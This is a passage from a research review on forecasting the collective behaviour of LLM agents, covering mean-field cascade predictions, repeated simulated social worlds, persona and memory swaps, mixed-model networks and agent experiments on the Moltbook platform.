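With invented values of .2, .5 and .9 for the three decisions, F is .20 after one sharing contact, .60 after two and .96 after three. An agent would have the same F if it drew a fixed threshold at the start, with a 20% chance of drawing 1, a 40% chance of 2 and a 36% chance of 3. Identical agents choose partly at random, so they can produce the same kind of spread that required people with different thresholds in Granovetter's crowd.

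The next step is a mean-field calculation, which replaces an agent's particular contacts with average ones. Let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link ends up sharing, and let ρ be the share of agents that are seeds. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σₖ wₖA(k, q).

Here wₖ is the probability that the agent at the end of the link has k contacts. Well-connected agents are more likely to be reached because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares if each of its other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q. It is the average of F(m, k) over the possible numbers m of sharing contacts. Applying the equation repeatedly from q = 0 gives rising values of q, which level off where the cascade stops. A similar average over all the agents and all their contacts then gives the final number of sharers.

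On the two denser networks, the solution jumps from a small cascade to one that covers most of the network when the seed reaches a certain size. The table gives the predicted share of seeds at which the post reaches half of the agents.

| Post | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
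| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop migration | not by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Baumann and Starnini also ran the full simulations, with a live query for every decision and usually 100 cascades at each of 12 seed sizes. The tipping points for the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the random network with five contacts and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs. Both ranges are close to the predicted ones.

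Baumann and Starnini say they expected this agreement. An agent's decision depended only on the post, m and k, and they had measured every combination of the three that occurred. The result shows that the mean-field shortcut works on these networks, so a forecaster does not need to run new queries for each one. But the post about the police and, to a lesser extent, the one about limiting migration spread slightly more easily than predicted. The reason is not obvious, since the live agents received the same prompts as in the measurement. One possible explanation is small errors in f, which a cascade amplifies near its tipping point.

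### When one sharer is enough

In Watts' model, a post can spread from a very small seed only if each new sharer leads to more than one further sharer on average. On a random network where agents average two contacts, an agent that gets the post from one contact has two others on average, because links lead more often to well-connected agents. Early in a cascade, those other contacts have usually seen nobody else share, so each shares with probability f(1, k).

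Suppose first that f(1, k) is the same for every k. If it is .82, as for the gun post with three contacts, each sharer produces on average 2 × .82 = 1.64 new sharers. Those produce 2.7 more, and the post keeps spreading until few agents are left to reach. If it is .23, as for the police post, each sharer produces .46 new sharers, those produce .21, and the spread dies out.

The actual response to the gun post is not constant. The exact number of new sharers per sharer is

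Σₖ wₖ(k − 1)f(1, k).

On this network, 27% of links lead to an agent with two contacts and another 27% to one with three. Each group's contribution is its fraction of links, times the onward contacts per agent, times the chance of sharing after a single contact. This gives .27 × 1 × 1.00 = .27 for the first group and .27 × 2 × .82 = .44 for the second. Baumann and Starnini report a total of .79, which leaves about .08 for all agents with four or more contacts. Those agents account for 1.19 of the average of two onward contacts per link, so their average chance of sharing after a single contact must be only 6% or 7%.

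The gun post's total of .79 narrowly fails the condition, and a chain of sharers starting from one seed eventually dies out. But with 1.6% of agents as seeds, some chains meet, agents that see two sharing contacts keep the cascade going, and the post reaches about 73% of the network. For the other three posts, the total is between .03 and .33, and the number of sharers grows gradually with the number of seeds.

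### Ignoring the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini tested whether a forecaster needs the whole table by averaging the responses over all the values of k (the number of contacts) in a network, so that the response depended only on the fraction of contacts sharing. On the network with hubs, the averaged response predicted that every post would tip with seeds of 1% of agents or fewer, while the full table puts the tipping points between 4% and 13%. The averaged response gives tipping points that are too low because it counts each value of k once, however many agents have that many contacts. Agents with ten or more contacts, who respond to smaller fractions, make up 11% of that network but 94% of the average.

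Giving common values of k more weight reduces the error in the predicted number of sharers from 14% of the network to 9%, averaged over all posts and networks. Weighting each value by how often a cascade reaches agents with that value reduces the error to 7.6%. Some error remains in all twelve cases, and for some posts weighting makes it larger.

The averaged response can also underestimate sharing. On the sparse network, it gives an agent a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when one of its three contacts has shared it, but the measured chance is 82%, so the forecast misses the cascade entirely. A forecaster can't fix this with a standard correction for the network, because both the size and the direction of the error depend on the post.

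Predictions are even worse when they rely on a measurement from one large group. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post spread across every network from the smallest seed when they matched the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, but hardly any post spread when they matched the number.

Itkin's work suggests that a single average response is good enough for large groups in which all agents react to the same population-wide figure, such as an inflation rate, because the model's error shrinks as the group grows. If each agent reacts to its own neighbours instead, the error can persist at any group size. For example, suppose that agents share a message only when more than half of their contacts have shared it. If every agent sees that 40% of its contacts have shared it, nobody shares. If half the agents see 20% and half see 60%,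 the average is still 40%, but half of them share.

An agent's number of contacts matters less to how it responds when it never sees that number. Passaro and colleagues placed agents that always use one word in networks that had already agreed on another, and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share needed was 3% of agents when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. These simulations give hubs the same responses as everyone else, which is reasonable when agents see only one partner at a time.

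In the shared-budget example, a developer whose agents each see three other agents' withdrawals should test an agent while showing it three others' withdrawals. Showing it all nine could give the wrong response, even if the fraction of greedy agents were the same.

### If-then responses and trait scores

All 1,000 agents in a cascade run on the same model with the same instructions, so a personality questionnaire would not distinguish between them. A general score for willingness to share would also help little, because it would average over the situations that determine the outcome. For agents with 20 contacts, the four posts have nearly the same midpoint. But on the sparse network, the gun post needs less than a tenth as many seeds as any of the others, because of how agents with two or three contacts respond to a single sharer.

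The forecast depends on a table of if-then responses, like Mischel and Shoda's profiles of children but with about 10,000 situations instead of five. Each entry has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. But the table covers only one model under one prompt, so it doesn't show how agents with different personas would differ.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, either a profile or an area of expertise. Groups of 32 agents discussed political statements or mathematics problems for eight rounds, and the program sorted each agent's incoming messages by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly contacts. El and colleagues then fitted a rule in which the log odds of an agent's next opinion are the sum of its persona's leaning on the question, the influence of friendly contacts and the influence of unfriendly ones.

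On new questions, the rule predicted an agent's next opinion with 75% to 86% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Predictions from the persona and the question alone were 45% to 61% accurate, and close to guessing for three of the four models. This comparison puts personas at some disadvantage, because El and colleagues gave the rounds in which agents changed their opinion as much weight as the far more common rounds in which they didn't, and a fixed leaning can't predict both a change and the change back. Even so, other agents' opinions clearly provided information that the persona didn't.

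The rule also worked on types of network that El and colleagues had not used for fitting, and in a mixed group of 64 agents running on GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with an accuracy of 80% to 82%. But they fitted it to agents that were already interacting, so these results don't show that tests of isolated agents are enough. Predicting all eight rounds from the first opinions was harder, and accuracy was 61% to 77% for the four original models. When El and colleagues reran a group with the same personas, network and question, it often ended differently. The rule reproduced the frequency of each kind of ending to within about 3 to 5 percentage points on average, but it did not reliably predict which group would have which ending.

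### Agents that see and remember more

Baumann and Starnini used a single wording of the prompt and Mistral 7B, a model far smaller than today's leading ones. Changing the prompt can change the response considerably. In Itkin's simulated economy, for example, simple models fitted to DeepSeek's decisions stood in for households. Asking DeepSeek to reason before deciding changed the correlation between unemployment and inflation from −.43 to −.73, although it was given the same figures.

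Baumann and Starnini recorded a random yes or no when the model declined to take a position five times in a row. A model that refused every time would appear to share half the time. If a model often refuses to endorse political posts, this rule could produce a cascade that the agents would never start.

The formula for repeated exposure treats each decision as independent, so it would not hold for an agent with memory. An agent that remembers declining a post twice may be more likely to decline again, or may give in to the growing pressure. In Itkin's measurements of how DeepSeek updates an attitude, earlier interactions had 47% as much weight as the current one. That weight was concentrated in the most recent of them, so a forecaster might need to record only a few past steps.

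Deployed agents may also see who shared a post and what they wrote about it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), a model's susceptibility changed when its peers ran on a different model, and some peers had the opposite of the intended effect. Predicting cascades in a mixed population may therefore require measuring a separate response for each pairing of models. The mean-field calculation also assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other, which is often false in friendship networks.

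Baumann and Starnini suggest adding such factors one at a time, measuring responses first for each persona and then for each history, until the predictions match the full simulations. Each addition multiplies the number of situations to measure. The number of queries already grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, and ten personas would raise the total from two million to twenty million per post.

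## Simulated social networks and societies

When agents have personas and memories and choose whom to talk to, they can face too many situations for anyone to measure in advance, so researchers run the whole society and observe it. Zhang, Liu and Song (2026), in *Beyond Preset Identities*, followed ten GPT-4o agents in a simulated café for 75 steps. Mason, a staff member, and Jonas, a tourist, exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps, then exchanged 25 messages in the last 25 steps, more than any other pair.

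One run cannot show whether Mason and Jonas would pair up again. One of the café's 45 possible pairs has to rank first. Their pairing might result from their personas, from a confrontation the researchers introduced at step 51, or from a chance remark.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much runs can differ. Thirty simulated residents argued about a waste incinerator, and the researchers ran each condition ten times. When a newcomer made emotional economic arguments, an average of 17.3% of residents changed their position while distrusting the newcomer. The standard deviation between runs was 11.2 percentage points, so a single run could easily have given 6% or 28%.

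### What repetition adds

Nearly all studies of LLM-agent social simulations report only one run, according to reviews cited by Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. Tomašević and colleagues compare this to drawing conclusions from a single case study, and they ran their own simulated technology forum 30 times. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations and could not determine the number of runs for 37% of them.

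Repeating a simulation from the same starting state shows how much its results vary by chance. It also lets researchers test whether an outcome recurs more often than expected by chance. For example, they can calculate how many pairs of agents should become close in four runs out of ten by chance alone, and compare that with the number that do.

Repeating a simulation under one set-up doesn't show what would happen under another. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game with 24 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents and two letters, and ran eight versions of it 20 times each. In the original game, the model is prompted to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, groups settled on the letter M in 35% of runs. When the prompt instead addressed the model as the player, all 20 groups settled on M. The other six versions changed details such as the format of the memory, and groups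 settled on M in 30% to 55% of runs, which is consistent with both letters being equally likely.

Tests of single agents gave the wrong prediction for the group. When addressed as the player, an agent with an empty memory chose M less often than before (59% instead of 68%), and after two failed rounds it favoured Q. But these tests covered only seven of the 1,365 possible memories, so they could easily have missed those that decided the outcome.

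### Ten runs of one world

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough use of repetition so far, in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They put 50 agents in a world without tasks or goals. Each agent had a persona from a bank of synthetic Americans and a memory it wrote itself. Agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and they chose their own partners. An agent ran when it received a notification or had been idle for 30 minutes.

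The researchers ran this world ten times, for about 700 hours in total. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, and every run began with the same personas and schedule and with empty memories. The runs therefore differed only because of randomness in the model's output and its effect on the timing of events. To test agents without disturbing the world, the researchers copied them at set times and tested the copies.

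In all ten worlds, agents talked to many others at first and to very few later. Two agents counted as in contact during an hour if one messaged, mentioned or read the other. A pair that had recently made contact lost it in the next hour 57% of the time, and a pair that had lost contact resumed it only 1.4% of the time. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as lasting once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. On average, a world had 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225.

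They also compared 37 measures, such as network density and the rate at which pairs fell silent, across the ten worlds and found 32 of them stable. The criterion was lenient, since a measure passed if its standard deviation across worlds was below 71% of its mean. The number of lasting pairs, for example, could typically have ranged from about 25 to 135 and still passed. Most measures varied much less, with a median of 17% among the 31 for which the researchers report details.

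The five measures that failed assessed whether agents preferred partners who resembled them or came from the same region. Their averages were close to zero, so they were very unlikely to pass a test that compares a measure's spread with its mean. The failures indicate that agents had little such preference, not that the worlds were erratic.

### Whether the same pairs form again

Totals can be stable even if different agents pair up each time. Two worlds could each have 81 lasting pairs and none in common. Sociable agents have many partners in every world, though, so some pairs will recur by chance.

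To allow for this, Alisch and colleagues shuffled the partners within each world. If Ann and Bob were a lasting pair and so were Cat and Dan, a shuffle might pair Ann with Dan and Cat with Bob. Each agent keeps the same number of partners, but the partners are chosen at random. The table compares the actual counts with the average over 400 shuffles, and with a simpler calculation in which every pair is equally likely to last.

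| The pair lasted in | Actual pairs | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected after shuffling partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 world | 544 | 605 | 549 |
| at least 2 | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| at least 3 | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| at least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| at least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Twenty-three pairs lasted in four or more worlds, nearly twice as many as sociability alone would explain. At most 2.5% of shuffles produced more than 18 such pairs. Some particular pairs therefore tend to form again in different worlds.

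But this helps a forecaster very little. The counts imply that a pair that lasted in one world had a 10.9% chance of lasting in another, compared with 6.6% for a random pair. After shuffling, the chance is still 9.4%, so most of the improvement comes from knowing which agents are sociable. About two-thirds of the pairs that ever lasted did so in only one world.

The agents' memories were empty at the start of each run, so pairs must recur because of something all ten runs had in common. The personas are the obvious candidate, but the schedule was also the same, and agents that wake up at similar times may be more likely to meet. Changing the schedule between runs would separate the two explanations.

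### What predicts a lasting pair

Similarity between agents had little effect on whether they stayed in touch, although people tend to befriend others like themselves. Similarity on two batteries of personality and survey questions had no detectable effect, and similarity between the texts of the personas had only a weak one.

The emotions and traits agents expressed when they first met predicted more. Alisch and colleagues ran each message through a separate language model and measured how strongly that model's activations pointed in directions associated with 11 emotions and 241 traits. For each pair, they took both agents' scores from the first two hours of contact and subtracted the average for all agents at that time. Two agents were aligned if they differed from the average in similar ways, for example if both were unusually loving.

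Aligned pairs in which both agents departed strongly from the average became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the base rate for emotions and 1.30 times for traits. The base rate was 4.2% per hour of contact, so these pairs' rates were a little over 5%. For misaligned pairs, the rate fell to as low as 0.69 times the base rate for emotions and 0.59 times for traits. Alignment made almost no difference unless both agents departed strongly from the average.

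In Fleeson's terms, the agents' momentary states mattered more than their averages. Agents that expressed similar things on average were also somewhat more likely to form lasting pairs, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the first contact. The effect of the first contact remained when they controlled for the averages.

The emotions and traits in an individual agent's reasoning also predicted its later behaviour, such as how much it posted. After an hour, these states explained 16% to 18% of the variation around the agent's own average. Their predictive power halved roughly every 60 to 90 minutes.

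A stricter test is to fit a model to nine worlds and predict which pairs last in the tenth. Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a pair that lasted above one that did not, so random guessing scores .50.

| Information about the pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Similarity of their personas | .55 |
| How active each agent was before they met | .55 |
| Emotions and traits at first contact | .65 |
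| How much they talked at first contact and whether both did, plus earlier activity | .75 |
| All of the above, plus the hour they met | .76 |

Expression at first contact was a useful predictor on its own, but it improved the score by only .001 when added to a model that already included how much the pair talked. Two agents in the same mood may talk more and stay in touch for that reason, or a lively conversation may put both in the same mood. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The amount of talk also has a built-in advantage as a predictor, because a lasting pair is defined as one that keeps in contact.

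### Other personas and other models

Alisch and colleagues repeated the analysis with personas from three other banks and with three other models. The last two columns show the rate at which aligned, strongly expressive pairs became lasting ones, relative to each set-up's base rate. These figures are averages over worlds, so those for the original set-up are slightly higher than the pooled 1.24 and 1.30.

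| Model | Personas | Worlds | Lasting partners per agent | Emotions | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Nemotron (original) | 10 | 3.2 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.5 | PersonaHub | 5 | about 5 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3.5 | Anthology | 5 | about 5 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3.5 | Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 13 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Nemotron | 10 | 2.6 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Nemotron | 1 | 23 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
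| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Nemotron | 1 | 39 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The effect of first contact was partly replicated with two of the other persona banks but disappeared with Llama. The first Llama world gave 1.39 for emotions, higher than the original result, but the next nine did not reproduce it. If the researchers had stopped after one world, they would have reported a successful replication.

The original set-up was the only one in which particular pairs recurred more often than sociability predicts. No pair lasted in four or more of the ten Llama worlds, although an effect as large as the original one would have produced between three and four such pairs. The tests of the other persona banks are less informative, because five worlds are too few to detect even the original effect. The question hardly makes sense for Gemini, because an agent that keeps in touch with 39 of the 49 others will have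 mostly the same partners in every world.

### Swapping personas and memories

After days in a simulated world, an agent has both its original persona and the memory it has written since. To compare their influence, Alisch and colleagues ran another world with a 51st agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave this agent's memory to copies of 20 ordinary agents without changing their personas. They also paired the authoritarian persona with the memories of ordinary agents. Every copy then completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

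The table shows how far the resulting agents were from the average ordinary agent, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | .19 | .60 |
| Authoritarian persona | .57 | .90 |

Swapping either the memory or the persona moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor on this scale, with the memory having a slightly larger effect. The two effects were nearly additive. The authoritarian memory added .41 with an ordinary persona and .33 with an authoritarian one.

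However, the memory is not independent of the persona. An agent with an authoritarian persona chose what to record and how to word it, so its memory probably contained many authoritarian statements. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would need memories of the same events written by agents with different personas. All 20 swaps also used the same donor, and a less extreme donor might give different results.

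The researchers then swapped some agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted the world. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting by then. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's memory and history took no actions in 24 hours, whereas an unaltered copy took 49 actions.

Another exchange involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. When Jacquelynn received Leonard's memory and history, she sent 1,148 messages instead of 53, and 37% of them went to Leonard's former partners. Mary, Leonard's regular partner, had sent him 574 messages in the unaltered run. After the exchange she sent him none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn instead.

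Swapping the personas of the same two agents changed how active they were but had little effect on whether they used private messages or public posts. Swapping their memory and history changed both. These results come from only a few agents in one world. Memory alone might have had a weaker effect, because a conversation history contains many examples of how an agent behaves.

An agent can also pick up habits from a history that a different base model produced. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had single agents complete series of related shopping, travel-planning and search tasks, and changed the model partway through. When a small Qwen model took over from a larger one, it began to write longer, more detailed searches like those in the history it inherited. When the larger model took over from the small one, it picked up the small model's habit of checking its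 work less often. The new model's success rate shifted towards the old model's even when the inherited history contained the same successes and failures as the new model's own history would have.

Summarising the history before handing it over reduced the copying. The small model completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the large model's full history and 14.7% with a summary, which may also have removed useful information. When the large model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with a summary.

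Choi and colleagues did not study groups, but their results complicate efforts to find the source of a tendency by swapping one component. If a tendency persists after the model is changed, it may still have come from the old model, through the memory that model wrote.

### Networks that mix base models

Alisch and colleagues ran each world in their experiments on a single model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) mixed two, three or four models in each of 214 simulated social networks, with ten agents per model. They used five open models, each with 20 to 32 billion parameters. The personas came from the profiles and past posts of agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. At each of 100 steps, about 30% of the agents had a turn to read and then write a post or comment.

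The researchers rotated the personas across the models, so each persona ran on different models in different networks. If a character is popular because of its persona, it should stay popular when the model changes.

To measure who attracts attention, they defined the excess engagement of model X's agents with model Y's agents as

H(X→Y) = (observed share of comments) / (expected share) − 1.

The observed share is the fraction of all comments that X's agents write on Y's posts, leaving out comments that agents write on their own posts. The expected share assumes that all agents comment equally often and choose authors at random:

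(n_X / n) × n_Y / (n − 1),

where n is the number of agents and n_X and n_Y are the numbers running on each model. When X and Y are the same model, n_Y − 1 replaces n_Y. With ten agents on each of two models, the expected share from X to Y is 10/20 × 10/19, or 26.3%. If the actual share is 35%, H is .33, meaning a third more comments than expected. A model that comments a lot will have a higher H towards everyone, so H partly reflects how talkative the commenters are.

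OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted more comments than expected from all five models, with an average H of .39 in networks of two or three models. Mistral's Magistral-Small attracted fewer than expected from all five. In matched comparisons, the same persona received 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral.

Roytburg and Ippolito then calculated the shares of variance in comments per post explained by the base model and by the persona. For the cross-validated figures, they adjusted for differences between runs, fitted the relationship on four-fifths of the data and predicted the rest.

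| Models in the network | Base model | Persona | Base model, cross-validated | Persona, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.5% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.6% | −7.0% |

The cross-validated figures are fairer, because an analysis with 43 personas can fit a lot of noise. A negative figure means the prediction was worse than using the average for everyone. By the cross-validated measure, base model and persona were equally informative in networks of two models, and the base model was far more informative in networks of four.

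Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that the base model's influence grows as networks become more mixed. Part of the growth comes from which models they included, since a factor's share of the variance depends on the range of values sampled. All 24 four-model networks contained both gpt-oss and Magistral, but only one of the ten possible pairs of models does. When the researchers left out one model at a time from the two-model networks, the base model's share ranged from 25.2% without Magistral to 2.3% without GLM-4, where the persona explained 13.3%.

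H also tends to rise with the number of models for arithmetical reasons. If one model's posts always attract twice as many comments as each rival's, it gets two-thirds of the comments with one rival, half with two and 40% with three. Compared with equal shares, that gives an H of about .33, .50 and .60, although the model's appeal hasn't changed. The averages for gpt-oss were about .28, .48 and .93, so this arithmetic could explain most of the first increase but less than half of the second.

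The attraction to gpt-oss held in three other combinations of four models, with an average H between .68 and .84. Magistral's unpopularity depended more on which other models were in the network. It came last in 23 of the 24 networks without Google's Gemma, but Gemma came last in 30 of the 39 networks that included it.

The platform's rules also mattered. The simulator stopped a model's agents from posting whenever their share of all posts was more than five percentage points above their fair share. When the researchers switched this rule off, GLM-4 wrote 74% to 83% of the posts, and in the three-model test with gpt-oss, the H for gpt-oss fell from .27 to −.52. The attraction therefore holds per post and may not occur on a platform where agents can post as much as they like. It also disappeared when every agent saw the same ranking of posts instead of a partly random one.

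The base model seems to influence how many comments a post receives through what it writes. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a post or comment 92% of the time, and the persona 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. Length and word choice were the best predictors of comments per post. Once the analysis included them, base model and persona each added less than one percentage point. The agents expressed their personas, but this had little effect on how many comments they received.

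A simulation with only one base model can't reveal any of this. If every agent runs on the same model, every comment goes from that model to itself, so the observed and expected shares are both 100% and H is zero by definition. The base model's share of the variance is also zero, and the persona may look like the main source of differences because it is one of the few things that vary. Running one network entirely on gpt-oss and another entirely on Magistral wouldn't help, because the attraction appears only when agents can choose between agents running on different models.

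### Which part of the agent matters

These experiments measured different outcomes, so they can't be used to rank the base model, the persona and the memory on a single scale. The base model had the clearest effect on the shape of the network and on who received attention. With the same personas, agents had 3.2 lasting partners on Qwen and 39 on Gemini, although the Gemini figure comes from only one simulated world.

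Personas strongly affected the traits that agents expressed and how active they were, but explained little about who received comments or which pairs lasted. An agent's choice of partners and channels depended more on its accumulated memory and conversation history than on its persona, at least in the few live exchanges. Personas can still matter for other outcomes, and an experiment on a live platform found that they had the largest effect on agents' behaviour.

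Comments received also differ from the other outcomes because they depend on what other agents do. Testing a gpt-oss agent on its own would not show that other agents prefer its posts. A forecaster would have to show those posts to the other models alongside competing posts and record which ones they answer.

No experiment has yet varied all three components in repeated, mixed worlds. Until one does, a developer who moves the ten agents with a shared budget to a new model should test it with the agents' existing memories. With empty memories, the new model might share the budget fairly, but memories full of overdrawing could lead it to continue the old model's habits.

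## Agents deployed on a live social platform

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum built for AI agents, which post, comment and vote in topic-based communities called submolts. People are supposed only to watch. The forum opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on March 10, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Researchers can place a few agents among other people's agents on Moltbook, but they know the settings of only their own, unlike in a simulated society, where every agent belongs to the experiment.

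The agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule and loads a set of text files into its input. The main files are SOUL.md, which contains the persona, AGENTS.md, which contains the operating rules, and HEARTBEAT.md, which contains the tasks for each time the agent wakes (*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). The base model is a separate setting, so an experimenter can change the model or any one file without changing the rest.

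### Thirteen agents for one week

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, deployed thirteen agents on a live social platform. A control agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default persona and rules. Four agents differed from it in the persona file, four in the base model and four in the operating rules. The software activated each agent about every 20 minutes for a week, or roughly 400 times. All the agents had the same task file, with instructions to answer comments, read the 25 newest posts, pick three to comment on, vote, and write a post if they had something to say.

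The table shows the average words per post or comment, question marks per sentence, contrasting phrases (such as "I disagree", "however" and "but") per sentence, and the number of communities the agent wrote in.

| Agent | What differed | Words | Questions | Contradiction | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | nothing | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | persona | 9 | 0% | 3.2% | 5 |
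| Explainer | persona | 261 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | persona | 122 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | persona | 84 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | model | 216 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | model | 191 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | model | 96 | 0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model | 144 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
| Maverick | rules: free to act, memory | 89 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Sentinel | rules: cautious, memory | 85 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
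| Drifter | rules: free to act, no memory | 66 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Ghost | rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

Average length ranged from 9 to 261 words across personas and, counting the control as the Gemini case, from 92 to 216 across models. Wilson and colleagues conclude that persona is the dominant influence, though they add that no component dominates on every measure. Their figures don't support their claim that the model had surprisingly little effect on the number of communities, which ranged from one to eight across models but only from four to nine across personas. An agent that writes more also has more chances to enter a new community, and the reported results don't include how often each agent wrote.

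### Whether persona is the dominant lever

The personas contained instructions about most of what the researchers measured. Oracle's instructions were to speak rarely, prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never ask questions. Explainer's were to explain every idea fully, and Contrarian's were to voice the view that nobody else had. The agents kept following these style instructions among strangers for a week, but this is weaker evidence that a persona also predicts behaviour it doesn't mention, such as whether an agreeable agent shares a budget.

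The comparison also depends heavily on Oracle. Explainer wrote 28 times as many words as Oracle, but only 3.1 times as many as Mirror, the persona that wrote the next fewest. Among the models, the one that wrote the most produced about 2.3 times as many words as the one that wrote the least.

Each condition had only one agent, so the results don't show how much a second agent with the same files would differ. The agents could also influence each other, and the Sonnet and GPT agents did talk to each other. The gap between Oracle and Explainer is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

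Ghost, which had no memory, visited eleven communities. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it forms no habits. But Drifter also had no memory, and it visited fewer communities than Maverick, which had memory. It is also unclear how much Ghost and Drifter forgot. Their memory files were off limits, but OpenClaw kept a continuous session for each agent, so earlier activity may still have been in their input.

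The messages that woke the agents also differed. The control and persona agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", so every session began with a reminder of the file under test. The model agents were told only to engage with the platform, and the rules agents were told to follow their operating rules. The four personas can be compared with each other, and so can the four models, but the model agents differ from the control in both model and message. All four model agents asked fewer questions and contradicted more than the control, and the different message could account for part of that.

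A better experiment would pair every persona with every model, use the same message throughout and run several copies of each pair. With four personas, four models and three copies of each pair, it would need 48 agents. It would also show whether the file that makes Gemini terse has the same effect on Opus.

### Why the base model mattered more in simulations

In the mixed-model simulations, an agent's base model mattered more than its persona for how many comments its posts received. That number depends on other agents, whereas Wilson and colleagues measured what the agent itself wrote.

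This explains only part of the difference, because the base model also shaped the wording in the simulations. Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier still identified the model 90% of the time when tested on personas that were new to it.

The personas in the thirteen-agent experiment were also stronger. They included instructions to write at length or avoid questions, whereas the profiles and past posts used as personas in the simulations indicated what a character talks about. Personas that differ more from one another account for more of the variance.

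The two results are therefore compatible. Post length was among the best predictors of comments in the simulations, so personas as extreme as Oracle and Explainer might affect engagement there too. Adding these personas to a mixed-model network would test this.

### Whether agents respond to the platform

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for change in Moltbook's wider population. They converted each post into a vector, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together, and ran three tests:

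- They compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. The average meaning moved only modestly, and agents did not move in a common direction.
- They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten moved towards the three with the most votes and away from the three with the fewest. The movement was about the same when they shuffled the votes.
- They compared 20 posts before and 20 after an agent commented on someone's post. Its own posts came no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

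They call this individual inertia. The most active agents drifted least, but this is partly because averaging over more posts reduces the measured drift. Wilson and colleagues attribute the inertia mainly to the persona file. Li and colleagues, who could not see those files, say the likely source is either the model or the initial prompt.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, conclude instead that social rewards pull agents away from their personas. For each agent, they compared the posts written before and after its most upvoted post with the description on its public profile. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their profile afterwards, and the average similarity fell from .35 to .26.

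But the measurements that suggest an effect of votes had no control group, and agents seem to move away from their profiles anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the similarity between their profiles and everything they had written so far fell from .51 on the first day to .48 on the seventh. Posts for minting a crypto token also made up 96% of all posts on February 9, so an agent that started posting them after its best post would appear to have abandoned its persona. The evidence against an effect of votes is stronger because it includes a shuffled comparison. Both sets of measurements could still be right if agents move away from their profiles for reasons unrelated to votes.

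The agents' profiles predicted little about their posts. Only 5.8% of posts matched their author's profile better than 95% of random pairings did, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is compatible with the thirteen-agent experiment, because a public profile may have little in common with the hidden persona file.

The evidence for inertia also has limits, because most agents had little feedback to respond to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received about 97% of upvotes, and Feng and colleagues found that 66% of posts received no comments. In many groups of ten posts, the highest- and lowest-scoring may have differed by only a vote or two.

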